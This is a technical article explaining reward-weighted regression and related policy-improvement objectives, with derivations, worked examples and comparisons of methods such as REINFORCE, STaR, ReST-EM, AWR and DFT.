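# Reward-weighted regression and policy-improvement objectives for training from reward signals

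## Policies, rewards and weighted samples

Reward-weighted regression is a family of methods for training a model from scores instead of correct answers. The model produces a batch of outputs, and something outside the model gives each one a number, called the reward. Training then raises the probability of those outputs, giving each a weight computed from its reward. This is a kind of reinforcement learning, in which a system improves its behaviour through trial and reward, but it takes the form of ordinary supervised learning on sampled outputs. A policy-improvement objective is a formula whose optimum earns more reward than the behaviour that training started from. Variants of reward-weighted regression are now standard in the later stages of training large language models. They differ in which model produced the outputs and in how the weight depends on the reward, and those two choices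 largely determine what the trained model does.

### The one-step problem

The model produces a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and the response receives a single number $r(x,y)$ as its reward. For example, $x$ might be an algebra problem, $y$ the model's full reply, and $r(x,y)$ equal to 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on this stage of training, contrasts this setup with classical reinforcement learning, where each action changes the situation the learner faces next. A language model's prompts come from a dataset, and its response to one prompt usually has no effect on which prompt follows. The literature calls such one-step problems bandits.

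A response is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. But the reward usually arrives only at the end, so *Back to Basics* (2024) argues for treating the whole response as one action.

When the model takes several actions in a row, $x$ becomes a state, $y$ an action that influences the next state, and $r$ the total reward over the whole sequence. The derivations below still hold if the log-probability of the response is replaced by the sum of the log-probabilities of the actions, because the environment's dynamics do not depend on the model's parameters and so drop out of the gradient.

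A policy is a probability distribution over responses $y$ given a prompt $x$. The policy in training is $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The sampling policy $q$, or behaviour policy, produced the samples. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began, and a penalty measures how far the trained policy has moved from it. The same model can serve as both the sampling and reference policies, as in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026), but the two can also differ, and they are easy to confuse when reading code.

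Sampling is on-policy when $q=\pi_\theta$ and off-policy otherwise. Exact on-policy sampling is hard to achieve. Lambert gives one to four gradient steps per batch as common practice, and after the first step the policy is no longer the one that generated the batch. Zhang adds that large training systems generate text on separate machines, which often run an older copy of the model, and that the generation and training software compute slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters. Rounding alone can cause this difference. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a 4-bit number format in which 0.5, 0.5 and 2 add up to 3 or 2, depending on the order of addition.

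Rewards may come from a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer, or from a program that checks the answer. Checkable rewards of 0 or 1 suit mathematics and code, and Lambert traces their spread through two openly documented training recipes, Tülu 3 and DeepSeek R1. With such a reward, the average reward on a prompt is the probability that the policy solves it. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this probability the pass rate, $p$. A policy that solves a problem in three out of ten attempts on average has $p=0.3$ on that problem.

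### The REINFORCE gradient

The natural goal is to maximise the expected reward,

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y).$$

Gradient ascent needs the derivative of $J$ with respect to $\theta$. The sum runs over every possible response, which is far too many to list, and no derivative passes through a program that marks an answer right or wrong. The way round both obstacles is the log-derivative trick. By the chain rule, $\nabla\log\pi_\theta=\nabla\pi_\theta/\pi_\theta$, so $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. Substituting,

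$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y \nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses, so we can estimate it by sampling. We draw some responses, compute for each the direction in parameter space that makes it more probable, multiply that direction by the response's reward, and average the results. The reward is used only as a number, so it doesn't need to be differentiable.

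Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this class of updates as REINFORCE and proved that, with a constant learning rate, the average update points along the gradient of expected reward. Individual updates are noisy, and Lambert notes that the noise is worse when rewards are sparse and most samples score 0 or 1. Williams also acknowledged that these algorithms had no general convergence theory and seemed prone to stopping at false optima.

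### Baselines and the advantage

The usual remedy for the noise is to subtract a number $b(x)$, the baseline, from the reward before multiplying. On average this changes nothing, provided the samples come from the current policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b(x)\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b(x)\,\nabla 1=0.$$

Probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The baseline may depend on the prompt but not on the response being scored. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) requires the baseline to be independent of that sample's reward, which allows baselines computed from other responses to the same prompt.

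A two-response example shows why a baseline helps. Suppose response A has reward 11, response B has reward 10, and the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of A, currently at even odds. The derivative of the log-probability is $+0.5$ for A and $-0.5$ for B. Without a baseline, sampling A gives an update of $+5.5$ and sampling B gives $-5$. The average, $+0.25$, is the correct gradient, but each update pushes hard towards whichever response was sampled. With a baseline of 10.5, A gives $0.5\times0.5=+0.25$ and B gives $(-0.5)\times(-0.5)=+0.25$, so the update is the same whichever response is sampled. Williams described the same effect in a learner with two outputs. If rewards are always positive and there is no baseline, the learner performs a biased random walk that can settle on the worse output, while any baseline between the two rewards makes every step go towards the better one.

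Now suppose the samples come from a slightly different policy that picks A 60% of the time. The average update is $0.6\times5.5-0.4\times5=1.3$ without a baseline and 0.25, as before, with the baseline. The baseline happens to restore the right answer here, but it has changed the average update, which it could not do on-policy, so the choice of baseline is now part of the training objective. Marek and Ryabinin illustrate this with a constant reward of 1, from which there is nothing to learn. The expected update is zero on-policy, but off-policy it is generally nonzero and pulls the trained policy towards the sampler.

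The most common baseline is the policy's average reward on the prompt, and subtracting it gives the advantage,

$$A(x,y)=r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y')\big],$$

which measures how much better a response is than the policy's average on the same prompt. With 0-or-1 rewards a correct response has advantage $1-p$ and an incorrect one $-p$, so at a pass rate of 0.3 the two values are 0.7 and $-0.3$. Lambert credits the advantage with the lowest variance theoretically possible. That is slightly too strong, since Williams had already observed that the baseline with the least variance is in general not the mean reward but another quantity that is harder to estimate. The simulations Williams cites found only a slight gain in speed from using it, so the mean is a sensible default.

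### Likelihood and the two directions of KL

Supervised learning trains on examples rather than a reward. Each example pairs a prompt $x$ with a response $y$ drawn from a fixed distribution $\pi^*(y\mid x)$, such as the answers of human experts. Maximum likelihood chooses $\theta$ to make these responses as probable as possible by minimising $-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$.

This is the same as minimising a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions that is zero when they agree and positive otherwise:

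$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_\theta)=\sum_y\pi^*(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\log\pi^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\log\pi_\theta].$$

The first term on the right does not involve $\theta$, so the likelihood loss and the KL differ by a constant and have the same gradient (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*). This KL, with the target first and the policy second, is called the forward KL. Swapping the two gives the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta,\pi^*)$, which averages over the policy's responses instead of the target's.

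The order matters because KL is not symmetric. Take two possible responses and natural logarithms:

| Target | Policy | Forward KL(target, policy) | Reverse KL(policy, target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.99, 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.61 |

Forward KL most heavily penalises a policy for giving too little probability to responses that are likely under the target. In the first row, the policy almost never produces a response that the target produces half the time, so the forward KL is larger. Reverse KL most heavily penalises giving too much probability to responses that are unlikely under the target. In the second row, the policy gives half its probability to a response that the target almost never produces, so the reverse KL is larger.

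*TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, points out that forward KL grows without limit as the policy's probability goes to zero on any outcome the target supports, whereas an outcome the policy never produces adds exactly zero to the reverse KL. If the target splits its probability equally between two responses and the policy produces only one, the reverse KL is still $\log 2$, about 0.69, because the policy gives that response more probability than the target does. The paper's conclusion that a policy can collapse onto one kind of output "without penalty" is therefore too strong, but it is nearly true for rare responses. If the target gives a response 1% and the policy drops it, spreading the lost probability in proportion over the rest, the reverse KL is about 0.01 and the forward KL is infinite.

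People often compress all this into a slogan, that forward KL covers the target and reverse KL seeks out a single peak. The slogan needs care. When the policy is flexible enough to match the target exactly, both divergences have the same minimum, and the direction matters only along the way. There is a further catch in reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the reference policy, where training maximises

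$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference. Maximising this expression is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL between the policy and a target distribution that depends on the reference policy, the reward and $\beta$. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that under common settings this target is itself concentrated on one region of high reward. A policy that loses its variety may therefore be fitting its target correctly, in which case the direction of the KL is not the cause.

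### Samples from another policy

The REINFORCE gradient is an average over responses from $\pi_\theta$. If the responses came from $q$ instead, the importance ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/q(y\mid x)$ corrects the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\,r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\right].$$

A response counts double if the current policy is twice as likely to produce it as the sampler was. The identity is exact as long as $q$ gives nonzero probability to everything $\pi_\theta$ can produce. For A and B above, the ratios are $0.5/0.6$ and $0.5/0.4$, and weighting by them returns the average update to 0.25 with or without a baseline.

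Weighting samples by the ratio $\pi_\theta/q$ causes high variance because a response that is rare under $q$ but common under $\pi_\theta$ gets an enormous ratio. Long responses make this worse because the ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more probable under the new policy, the product is about 21,000. Practical systems therefore usually apply the ratio token by token and cap it, though Marek and Ryabinin note that the cap brings back some of the bias the ratio was meant to remove.

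Many methods leave the ratio out altogether. Collect $N$ responses, compute a weight $w_i$ for each, hold both fixed, and minimise

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i).$$

This is a weighted likelihood. When every weight is 1, it is the supervised learning loss. When $w_i=r(x_i,y_i)$ and the samples are fresh from the current policy, a gradient descent step on it is a REINFORCE step. Lambert's policy-gradient code has the same form, with the advantage as the weight. The match with REINFORCE holds only for the first step on a set of samples. $L$ does not measure expected reward, so lowering it further on the same samples need not improve the policy.

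Adding a constant to every reward leaves the expected on-policy gradient unchanged, but it can change what a model learns from fixed samples. Marek and Ryabinin compare scoring right and wrong answers as 1 and 0 with scoring them as 0 and $-1$. On fixed samples, the first scoring gives supervised learning on the correct answers, while the second gives a loss that falls without limit as the probability of the wrong answers approaches zero. For positive rewards, Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux (2020) prove in *An operator view of policy gradient methods* that a REINFORCE step is one gradient step on the forward KL from a fixed distribution, which is the sampling policy reweighted by reward. Further steps on the same samples continue towards that distribution, whether or not it is the policy with the highest expected reward.

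## How the sampling policy and the weights fix the target

Ghosh and colleagues' result covers weighting by a positive reward, but the same algebra works for any non-negative weight and any sampling policy. The sampling policy and the weight determine one target distribution for each prompt, and maximising the weighted likelihood fits the model to it. We can therefore work out before training what a method would produce with unlimited samples and a perfect optimiser.

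### The identity

With unlimited samples, the weighted likelihood becomes an average over the sampling policy:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y q(y\mid x)\,w(x,y)\,\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Let $\bar w(x)=\sum_y q(y\mid x)\,w(x,y)$ be the prompt's mean weight, and define the target distribution as

$$\tilde\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{q(y\mid x)\,w(x,y)}{\bar w(x)}.$$

Dividing by the mean weight makes the probabilities sum to one. The definition needs weights that are never negative and a mean weight that is positive and finite. Since $q\,w=\bar w\,\tilde\pi$, we can substitute into the loss:

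$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\bar w(x)\sum_y\tilde\pi(y\mid x)\big(-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The inner sum is the ordinary likelihood loss for examples from $\tilde\pi$. As in supervised learning, it equals a forward KL plus a term without $\theta$, which here is the target's entropy $H(\tilde\pi)=-\sum_y\tilde\pi\log\tilde\pi$. So

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\bar w(x)\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi,\pi_\theta)\big]+\mathbb{E}_x\big[\bar w(x)\,H(\tilde\pi)\big].$$

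*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves the identity in this form (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). Only the first term affects training. Its KL divergence determines how probability is distributed among the responses to a prompt, and its mean weight determines how much that prompt counts relative to other prompts.

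The target depends on $q$ and $w$ only through their product, so sampling a response twice as often has the same effect on the target as doubling the response's weight. The proof treats $q$ and $w$ as constants. If they depend on the current policy, as in on-policy training, each update has its own target and the identity applies to one update at a time.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt asks for a short program, and the model can write only three. One passes none of the tests, one passes half and one passes all, for rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. Take the weight $\exp(r/\beta)$ with $\beta=0.5$, and compare two sampling policies:

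| Tests passed | Reward | Weight | First sampler | Its target | Second sampler | Its target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.179 | 0.90 | 0.739 |
| Half | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.30 | 0.292 | 0.09 | 0.201 |
| All | 1 | 7.39 | 0.20 | 0.529 | 0.01 | 0.061 |

For the first sampler, the products of probability and weight are 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478. They sum to 2.793, the mean weight, and dividing each product by this sum gives the target. The second sampler has the same rewards and weights, but its target still puts almost three quarters of the probability on the program that fails every test. In both cases the weights multiply the odds of full success against complete failure by 7.39, which raises the first sampler's odds from 0.4 to about 3 and the second's from 0.011 to only 0.082.

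The target also depends on the choice of weight. With the raw reward as the weight, the first sampler's target becomes (0, 0.429, 0.571). The failing program has zero reward, so its target probability is zero, compared with 18% under the exponentiated weights.

Which target is better depends on the objective. The raw-reward target has a higher average reward, 0.786 against 0.675. But if the objective is reward minus a KL penalty, with the first sampler as the reference policy and the same $\beta$, the exponentiated target scores higher, 0.514 against 0.409. The reason for exponentiating is that it gives the exact optimum of this objective. Shu and colleagues prove that any other target falls short of the optimum by $\beta$ times the reverse KL from the fitted target to the optimal one, here $0.5\times0.209=0.104$. More data and longer training can't close this gap, because they only bring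 the model closer to the raw-reward target.

The example also shows why training loss is a poor guide to model quality. If the model starts out equal to the first sampler, its initial loss under the exponentiated weights is 3.71. Of this, 2.81 is the entropy term, which training cannot reduce, and 0.90 is the KL term. The entropy term depends on the weighting, so a lower loss under one weighting than under another does not mean a better model.

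### How much each prompt counts

The two samplers could also be the same model on an easier prompt and a harder one. The mean weights are then 2.79 and 1.22, so a given KL error adds 2.3 times as much to the loss on the easier prompt. With raw rewards, the mean weights are 0.35 and 0.055, and the ratio rises to 6.4. Multiplying all of a prompt's weights by a constant changes these ratios but doesn't change any prompt's target. Dividing each prompt's weights by their mean makes all prompts count equally.

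Prompt weights affect the final policy because real models share parameters across prompts and training stops early, so the model does not match every target exactly. If it did, every KL would be zero and the weights would make no difference. Shu and colleagues attribute a common problem to these weights, which is that easy prompts with many highly weighted successes dominate the update. Song and colleagues show that, with 0-or-1 rewards, REINFORCE and maximum likelihood reinforcement learning differ only in their prompt weights. Both fit the same target, the policy's own correct responses, but REINFORCE weights each prompt in proportion to its pass rate.

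The same reasoning helps explain a result from robotics-style control. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, trained simulated characters with weights $\exp(A/\beta)$, where earlier work had exponentiated the total reward. Subtracting a baseline $b(x)$ inside the exponential gives

$$\exp\big((r-b)/\beta\big)=\exp(-b/\beta)\,\exp(r/\beta),$$

which rescales every weight in a state by the same factor. The target within each state stays as it was, yet Peng and colleagues found that the baseline greatly improved performance. Most of the gain probably comes from how much each state counts. Without a baseline and with $\beta=1$, a state where every action earns 5 points more counts $e^5\approx148$ times as much, whether or not there is anything to learn there. They also cap large weights, so the baseline affects which weights reach the cap.

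With raw-reward weights, by contrast, adding 1 to every reward in the example moves the target from (0, 0.429, 0.571) to (0.370, 0.333, 0.296).

The weighted loss used by Peng and colleagues averages KLs over states, with each state counting in proportion to its mean weight, because the weights omit the state's normalising constant. Peng and colleagues present the loss as equal to an unweighted average, which is not quite right. *Offline Reinforcement Learning via High-Fidelity Generative Behavior Modeling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2022) includes the constant in the same loss.

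Chen and colleagues also show how a model can miss a target it cannot represent. Their test task places a car midway between two rewarding endpoints, so the target has one peak for driving left and another for driving right. Policies in such tasks are usually a single bell curve, which fits two equal peaks best when centred between them. The car then stays put, the only behaviour that earns no reward. Language models choose from a list of tokens and are much more flexible, but their form still limits how close training can get to the target that the identity gives.

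### Recovering a chosen target from another sampler

We can also run the identity backwards. Suppose we want a particular target $\pi^*$ but the samples come from some $q$. The product $q\,w$ has to be proportional to $\pi^*$, so the weight must be

$$w(x,y)=c(x)\,\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)},$$

where $c(x)$ is any positive number that depends only on the prompt. No other weight works. If $\pi^*$ is the reference policy tilted by exponentiated reward, this becomes

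$$w(x,y)=c'(x)\,\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $c'(x)$ is again a constant for the prompt. The correction factor is the reference probability over the sampling probability, and it equals 1 when the reference policy produced the samples. Leaving it out when $q\neq\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives a target built on $q$ instead.

If the first sampler is the reference but we draw from the second, the correction factors are $0.5/0.9=0.56$, $0.3/0.09=3.33$ and $0.2/0.01=20$. Multiplying them by the exponentiated weights gives 0.56, 9.06 and 147.8. Reweighting the second sampler's probabilities by these values and normalizing gives exactly the target (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). But the program that passes every test has 266 times the weight of the one that fails, and it appears on average only once in a hundred samples, so a batch of 100 has a 37% chance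 of missing it.

As with the importance ratio, $q$ must give positive probability to every response that $\pi^*$ can produce. If the sampler never produces the fully working program, no weight can give that program positive probability. The same weights on the other two responses then give (0.380, 0.620, 0), the desired target restricted to what the sampler can produce.

The correction can also be partial. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), a method for training language models on rewards from another AI system, penalizes KL divergence from both the sampling policy and the reference policy. The optimum of such an objective is a weighted geometric mean of the two policies, multiplied by an exponentiated advantage. The correction factor is $(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/q)^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the reference policy's share of the total penalty. With equal penalties, the factor of 20 above shrinks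 to about 4.5. The method's derivation assumes both policies give the response positive probability.

Reweighting can easily produce a target that gives the model nothing to learn. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) weights demonstrations by $w = \pi_\theta/q$ so that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) resembles training on the model's own outputs. For a likelihood loss with the weights held constant during each update, the target $q\,w$ is the current policy $\pi_\theta$, so with unlimited data and full support the average update is zero. Real datasets often have just one demonstration per prompt. The target on that prompt is then the demonstration itself, whatever its weight, and the ratio acts only as a prompt weight. Anything the model learns from this weighting therefore comes from which demonstrations are selected and how much each one counts.

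### Filtering and mixing data

Engineers often filter data to save computation, but filtering also changes the target because it gives each response a weight of 0 or 1. Keeping only programs that pass at least half the tests turns the first sampler's target into (0, 0.6, 0.4). The half-working program stays more likely than the fully working one because a filter preserves the relative probabilities of the responses it keeps. Filtering also changes the prompt weights. If training keeps every response above the cutoff, each prompt counts in proportion to its share of surviving responses, whereas keeping a fixed number per prompt weights the prompts equally. Capping large weights changes the target too. A cap of 5 on the exponentiated weights moves the first sampler's target to (0.216, 0.352, 0.432).

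*ReST-RL* (2025) drops prompts whose sampled rewards vary too little or are all low, on the grounds that they would teach the policy very little. If training then draws fresh responses for the remaining prompts, this filter only sets the dropped prompts' weights to zero and leaves the other targets unchanged, but those targets can change a great deal if training reuses the responses used to choose which prompts to drop.

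Suppose a prompt has a pass rate of 0.9, and we draw two samples and drop the prompt if both get the same reward. Every remaining pair has one right and one wrong answer, so the effective sampler is right half the time. With exponentiated weights at $\beta=0.5$, the target's pass rate is 0.985 without the filter and 0.881 with it. Training towards the filtered target would therefore make the model worse on this prompt than the policy that produced the samples, which has a pass rate of 0.9.

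Mixing sources changes $q$ directly. If half the samples for the program prompt come from each of the two samplers, the mixture is (0.7, 0.195, 0.105) and its target under exponentiated weights is (0.349, 0.264, 0.387). This differs from the midpoint of the two separate targets, (0.459, 0.246, 0.295), because the first sampler has the larger mean weight and so contributes more than half of the total weight.

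The target also depends on whether the mixture is measured in tokens or examples. Song and colleagues, who train on fixed text and newly generated responses with a single loss, can set each source's share either way. If one source's responses are ten times as long as another's, equal shares of tokens mean ten times as many examples from the source with short responses. Where the sources share a prompt, this shifts the target towards the short responses.

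### Published methods compared

The table below, adapted from Shu and colleagues, compares several methods by sampler, weight and target, with changes where a method's own paper gives a fuller account. STaR (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trains a model on its own reasoning when that reasoning reaches the right answer. The related method ReST trains on highly rewarded samples, and *Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplifies it to 0-or-1 rewards under the name ReST-EM. *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReFit for training on recorded conversations. VAR comes from *RLHF in an SFT Way* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025). DFT, from *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), reweights demonstrations without any reward. AWR comes from Peng and colleagues, and BOLT from Shu and colleagues.

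| Method | Sampling policy $q$ | Weight $w$ | Target, up to normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Current model, with a hint after a failure | 1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0 | The reasoning that survives |
| ReST | Original dataset plus model samples | 1 if the reward reaches a cutoff, otherwise 0 | $q$ restricted to high rewards |
| ReST-EM | Current model | Reward of 0 or 1 | $q$ restricted to successes |
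| ReFit | Policy that produced the recorded data | $r$ | $q\,r$ |
| AWR | Mixture of past policies | $\exp(A/\beta)$, capped | $q\exp(A/\beta)$, apart from the cap |
| VAR | Fixed preference dataset | $\exp(r/\beta)$ over an estimated constant | $q\exp(r/\beta)$ |
| DFT | Fixed demonstrations | Model's probability of each token | $q\,\pi_\theta$, token by token |
| BOLT | Reference policy | $\exp(r/\beta)$ over an estimated constant | $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$ |

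STaR's target is narrower than the full set of the model's successes because Zelikman and colleagues decode greedily, taking the most probable token at each step, which gives one line of reasoning per problem. If that reasoning reaches a wrong answer, they show the model the correct answer, ask for reasoning that leads to it, and delete the hint before training. These samples come from a different distribution, the model's responses given the answer. They can add reasoning to the target that the model would rarely have found alone, and they let training use problems that would otherwise have supplied no examples.

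The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes ReST as adding the model's samples to its original training set. ReST's sampling distribution is therefore a mixture of the two, and the target depends on their proportions.

VAR and BOLT have nearly the same weight but different targets. Du and colleagues derive VAR's weight for samples from the reference policy, then train on OffsetBias, a dataset of preferred and rejected responses. Their target is therefore that dataset's distribution tilted by reward, which matches the target they derive only if the reference policy produces responses in the same proportions as the dataset. Their estimate of the normalizing constant also varies with the response being weighted, because the sum that defines it includes that response. If that response's term dominates the sum, the reward cancels out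 of the weight.

The ReFit row covers only the basic version. Mukherjee and colleagues also propose a version with standardised rewards. Some of these rewards are negative, which makes some weights negative, so the product $q\,w$ is no longer a probability distribution.

### Weights set token by token

A response-level weight multiplies the log-probability of every token in the response by the same number. Token-level weights can differ within a response, which gives each prefix (the text so far) its own target for the next token. Shu and colleagues prove that token weights reproduce a response-level loss only if each token's weight equals the average response weight over all samples that share that token and the prefix before it. Other token weights generally lead to a different target.

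DFT shows how large the difference can be. Wu and colleagues first derive a response-level version, which weights each demonstration by the model's probability of the whole response. They then switch to token probabilities for numerical stability, which also changes the target. Suppose the demonstrations contain two two-token responses equally often. The model gives the first response's tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, and the second's 0.2 and 0.9. The response weights are 0.08 and 0.18, so the response-level target gives the second response a probability of 69%. With token weights, the split between the responses depends only on the first token, and the target gives the first response a probability of 80%.

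*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes the token-level update differently. When a prefix has only one demonstrated next token, the identity makes that token the whole target and its probability $p_y$ the prefix's weight. The paper instead sets the weight to 1 and uses the target that gives the same gradient. This target is a blend, with a share $p_y$ on the demonstrated token and $1-p_y$ on the model's current distribution. At $p_y=0.1$, nine tenths of the target is what the model already predicts. Both descriptions give the same update, so "targets" in different papers may not be comparable.

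Token weights also do not change the prefixes the model trains on. Li, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that DFT and two similar methods all put non-negative weights on demonstrated tokens, and note that the text before each token still comes from the demonstrations. Such methods can change what the model learns to write next in a given context, but they do not train it on the contexts that its own earlier tokens would create.

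## Weights proportional to reward, and imitation of successes

The simplest weight is the reward itself. When the current policy produces the samples, the target is that policy multiplied by the reward, so if one response earns twice as much as another, its odds against the other double. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed an early rule of this kind, Hinton's 1989 relative payoff procedure. The procedure does not follow the gradient of expected reward and can change the parameters by large amounts in one step, but they proved that, under certain conditions, each step raises the mean reward. Their proof maps the procedure onto expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method for fitting models with unobserved variables, and most later work on reward-weighted regression starts from that mapping.

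### A lower bound on expected reward

Take a single prompt, leave $x$ out of the notation, and assume that rewards are never negative. The expected reward is $J(\theta)=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\,r(y)$. Let $\nu$ be any distribution over the responses that earn some reward. Then

$$\log J(\theta)=\log\sum_y\nu(y)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y)\,r(y)}{\nu(y)}\;\ge\;\sum_y\nu(y)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)\,r(y)}{\nu(y)}.$$

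This is Jensen's inequality: the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The gap between the two sides is $\mathrm{KL}(\nu,\tilde\pi)$, where $\tilde\pi(y)=\pi_\theta(y)\,r(y)/J(\theta)$ is the reward-weighted target with the current policy as the sampler. EM raises the right-hand side in two alternating steps:

1. **Reweight.** Hold the policy fixed and choose $\nu$ to close the gap. The answer is $\nu=\tilde\pi$.
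2. **Refit.** Hold $\nu$ fixed and choose new parameters $\theta'$ to raise the bound. Only $\sum_y\nu(y)\log\pi_{\theta'}(y)$ depends on them, so this step is weighted likelihood.

After the first step the bound equals $\log J(\theta)$, so whatever the second step adds to the bound, $\log J$ must gain at least as much:

$$\log\frac{J(\theta')}{J(\theta)}\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi,\pi_\theta)-\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi,\pi_{\theta'}).$$

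A new policy that is closer to the target than the old one has a higher expected reward, however far the parameters moved. In the three-program example, with the first sampler (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, the KL from the target to the sampler is 0.753. An exact fit is guaranteed a mean reward of at least $0.35\times e^{0.753}=0.743$, and it reaches 0.786. A less accurate fit that only lowers the KL to 0.5 is still guaranteed at least 0.45.

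With many prompts, the same argument applies to prompts and responses jointly, so it guarantees only the average reward over all prompts, and the reward on any one of them can fall. *Beyond Human Data* derives the bound separately for each prompt, but its training loss leaves out each prompt's normalising constant, so the guarantee again covers only the average. (Keeping the constant gives the prompt weights of maximum likelihood reinforcement learning.) The bound also assumes that the new policy fits the target better than the old one did. STaR and ReST-EM both restart from the original pretrained model at every round to limit overfitting, so each round has to reach that better fit starting from the pretrained model instead of the previous policy.

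### Weighted regression on robot arms

The name comes from *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (Peters and Schaal, 2007). Peters and Schaal wanted to find the joint commands that give a robot's hand a desired acceleration. Many combinations of commands produce the same motion, and the reward is highest for those that require the least effort. The textbook solution needs an accurate physical model of the arm, and small errors in that model can make the arm unstable, so they wanted to learn the commands from trials.

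Their policy is a bell curve whose centre is a linear function of features of the state. For such a policy the refit step has an exact solution,

$$\theta'=(\Phi^\top W\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top W Y,$$

where $\Phi$ holds the state features, $Y$ the actions tried, and the diagonal matrix $W$ the normalised weights. This is ordinary linear regression of actions on states in which better-rewarded actions count for more. It has no learning rate to tune.

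A bell curve can center between two good actions, as with the car that stays still between two goals. Peters and Schaal avoid this by splitting the robot's states into small regions, each with its own linear controller. Within a region, averaging several commands that produce the desired motion gives a command that also produces it.

Rewards in this problem are negative and unbounded, so Peters and Schaal first transform them into positive weights. Each weight is $\exp(-c/\beta)/\beta$, where $c$ is a positive cost (which they write as $r$). They also learn the temperature $\beta$ by maximising the same EM bound, which sets $\beta$ to the weighted average cost of the current samples. If all the costs halve, $\beta$ halves too, and the weights stay as selective as before. With a fixed temperature, the weights would become nearly equal as the costs approached zero. In a one-dimensional test,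 the adaptive version converged about four times faster and helped avoid local optima.

Peters and Schaal tested the method on two simulated arms, starting from data gathered by random movements. The three-joint arm learned to trace a figure of eight after about two hours of real-time training, with commands almost identical to the analytical optimum. The seven-joint arm took about six hours and followed the path nearly as well, but its commands were further from the optimum. The experiments show that the method works on smooth control problems with a good initial policy, but they don't compare it with other learning algorithms.

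*Policy search for motor primitives in robotics* (Kober and Peters, 2010) extends the EM bound from single actions to whole movements and compares five algorithms on two simulated reaching tasks. The extended version of reward-weighted regression did worse than all the others, including plain policy gradients. The paper's own algorithm, PoWER (Policy learning by Weighting Exploration with the Returns), did best, although it maximises the same bound as reward-weighted regression.

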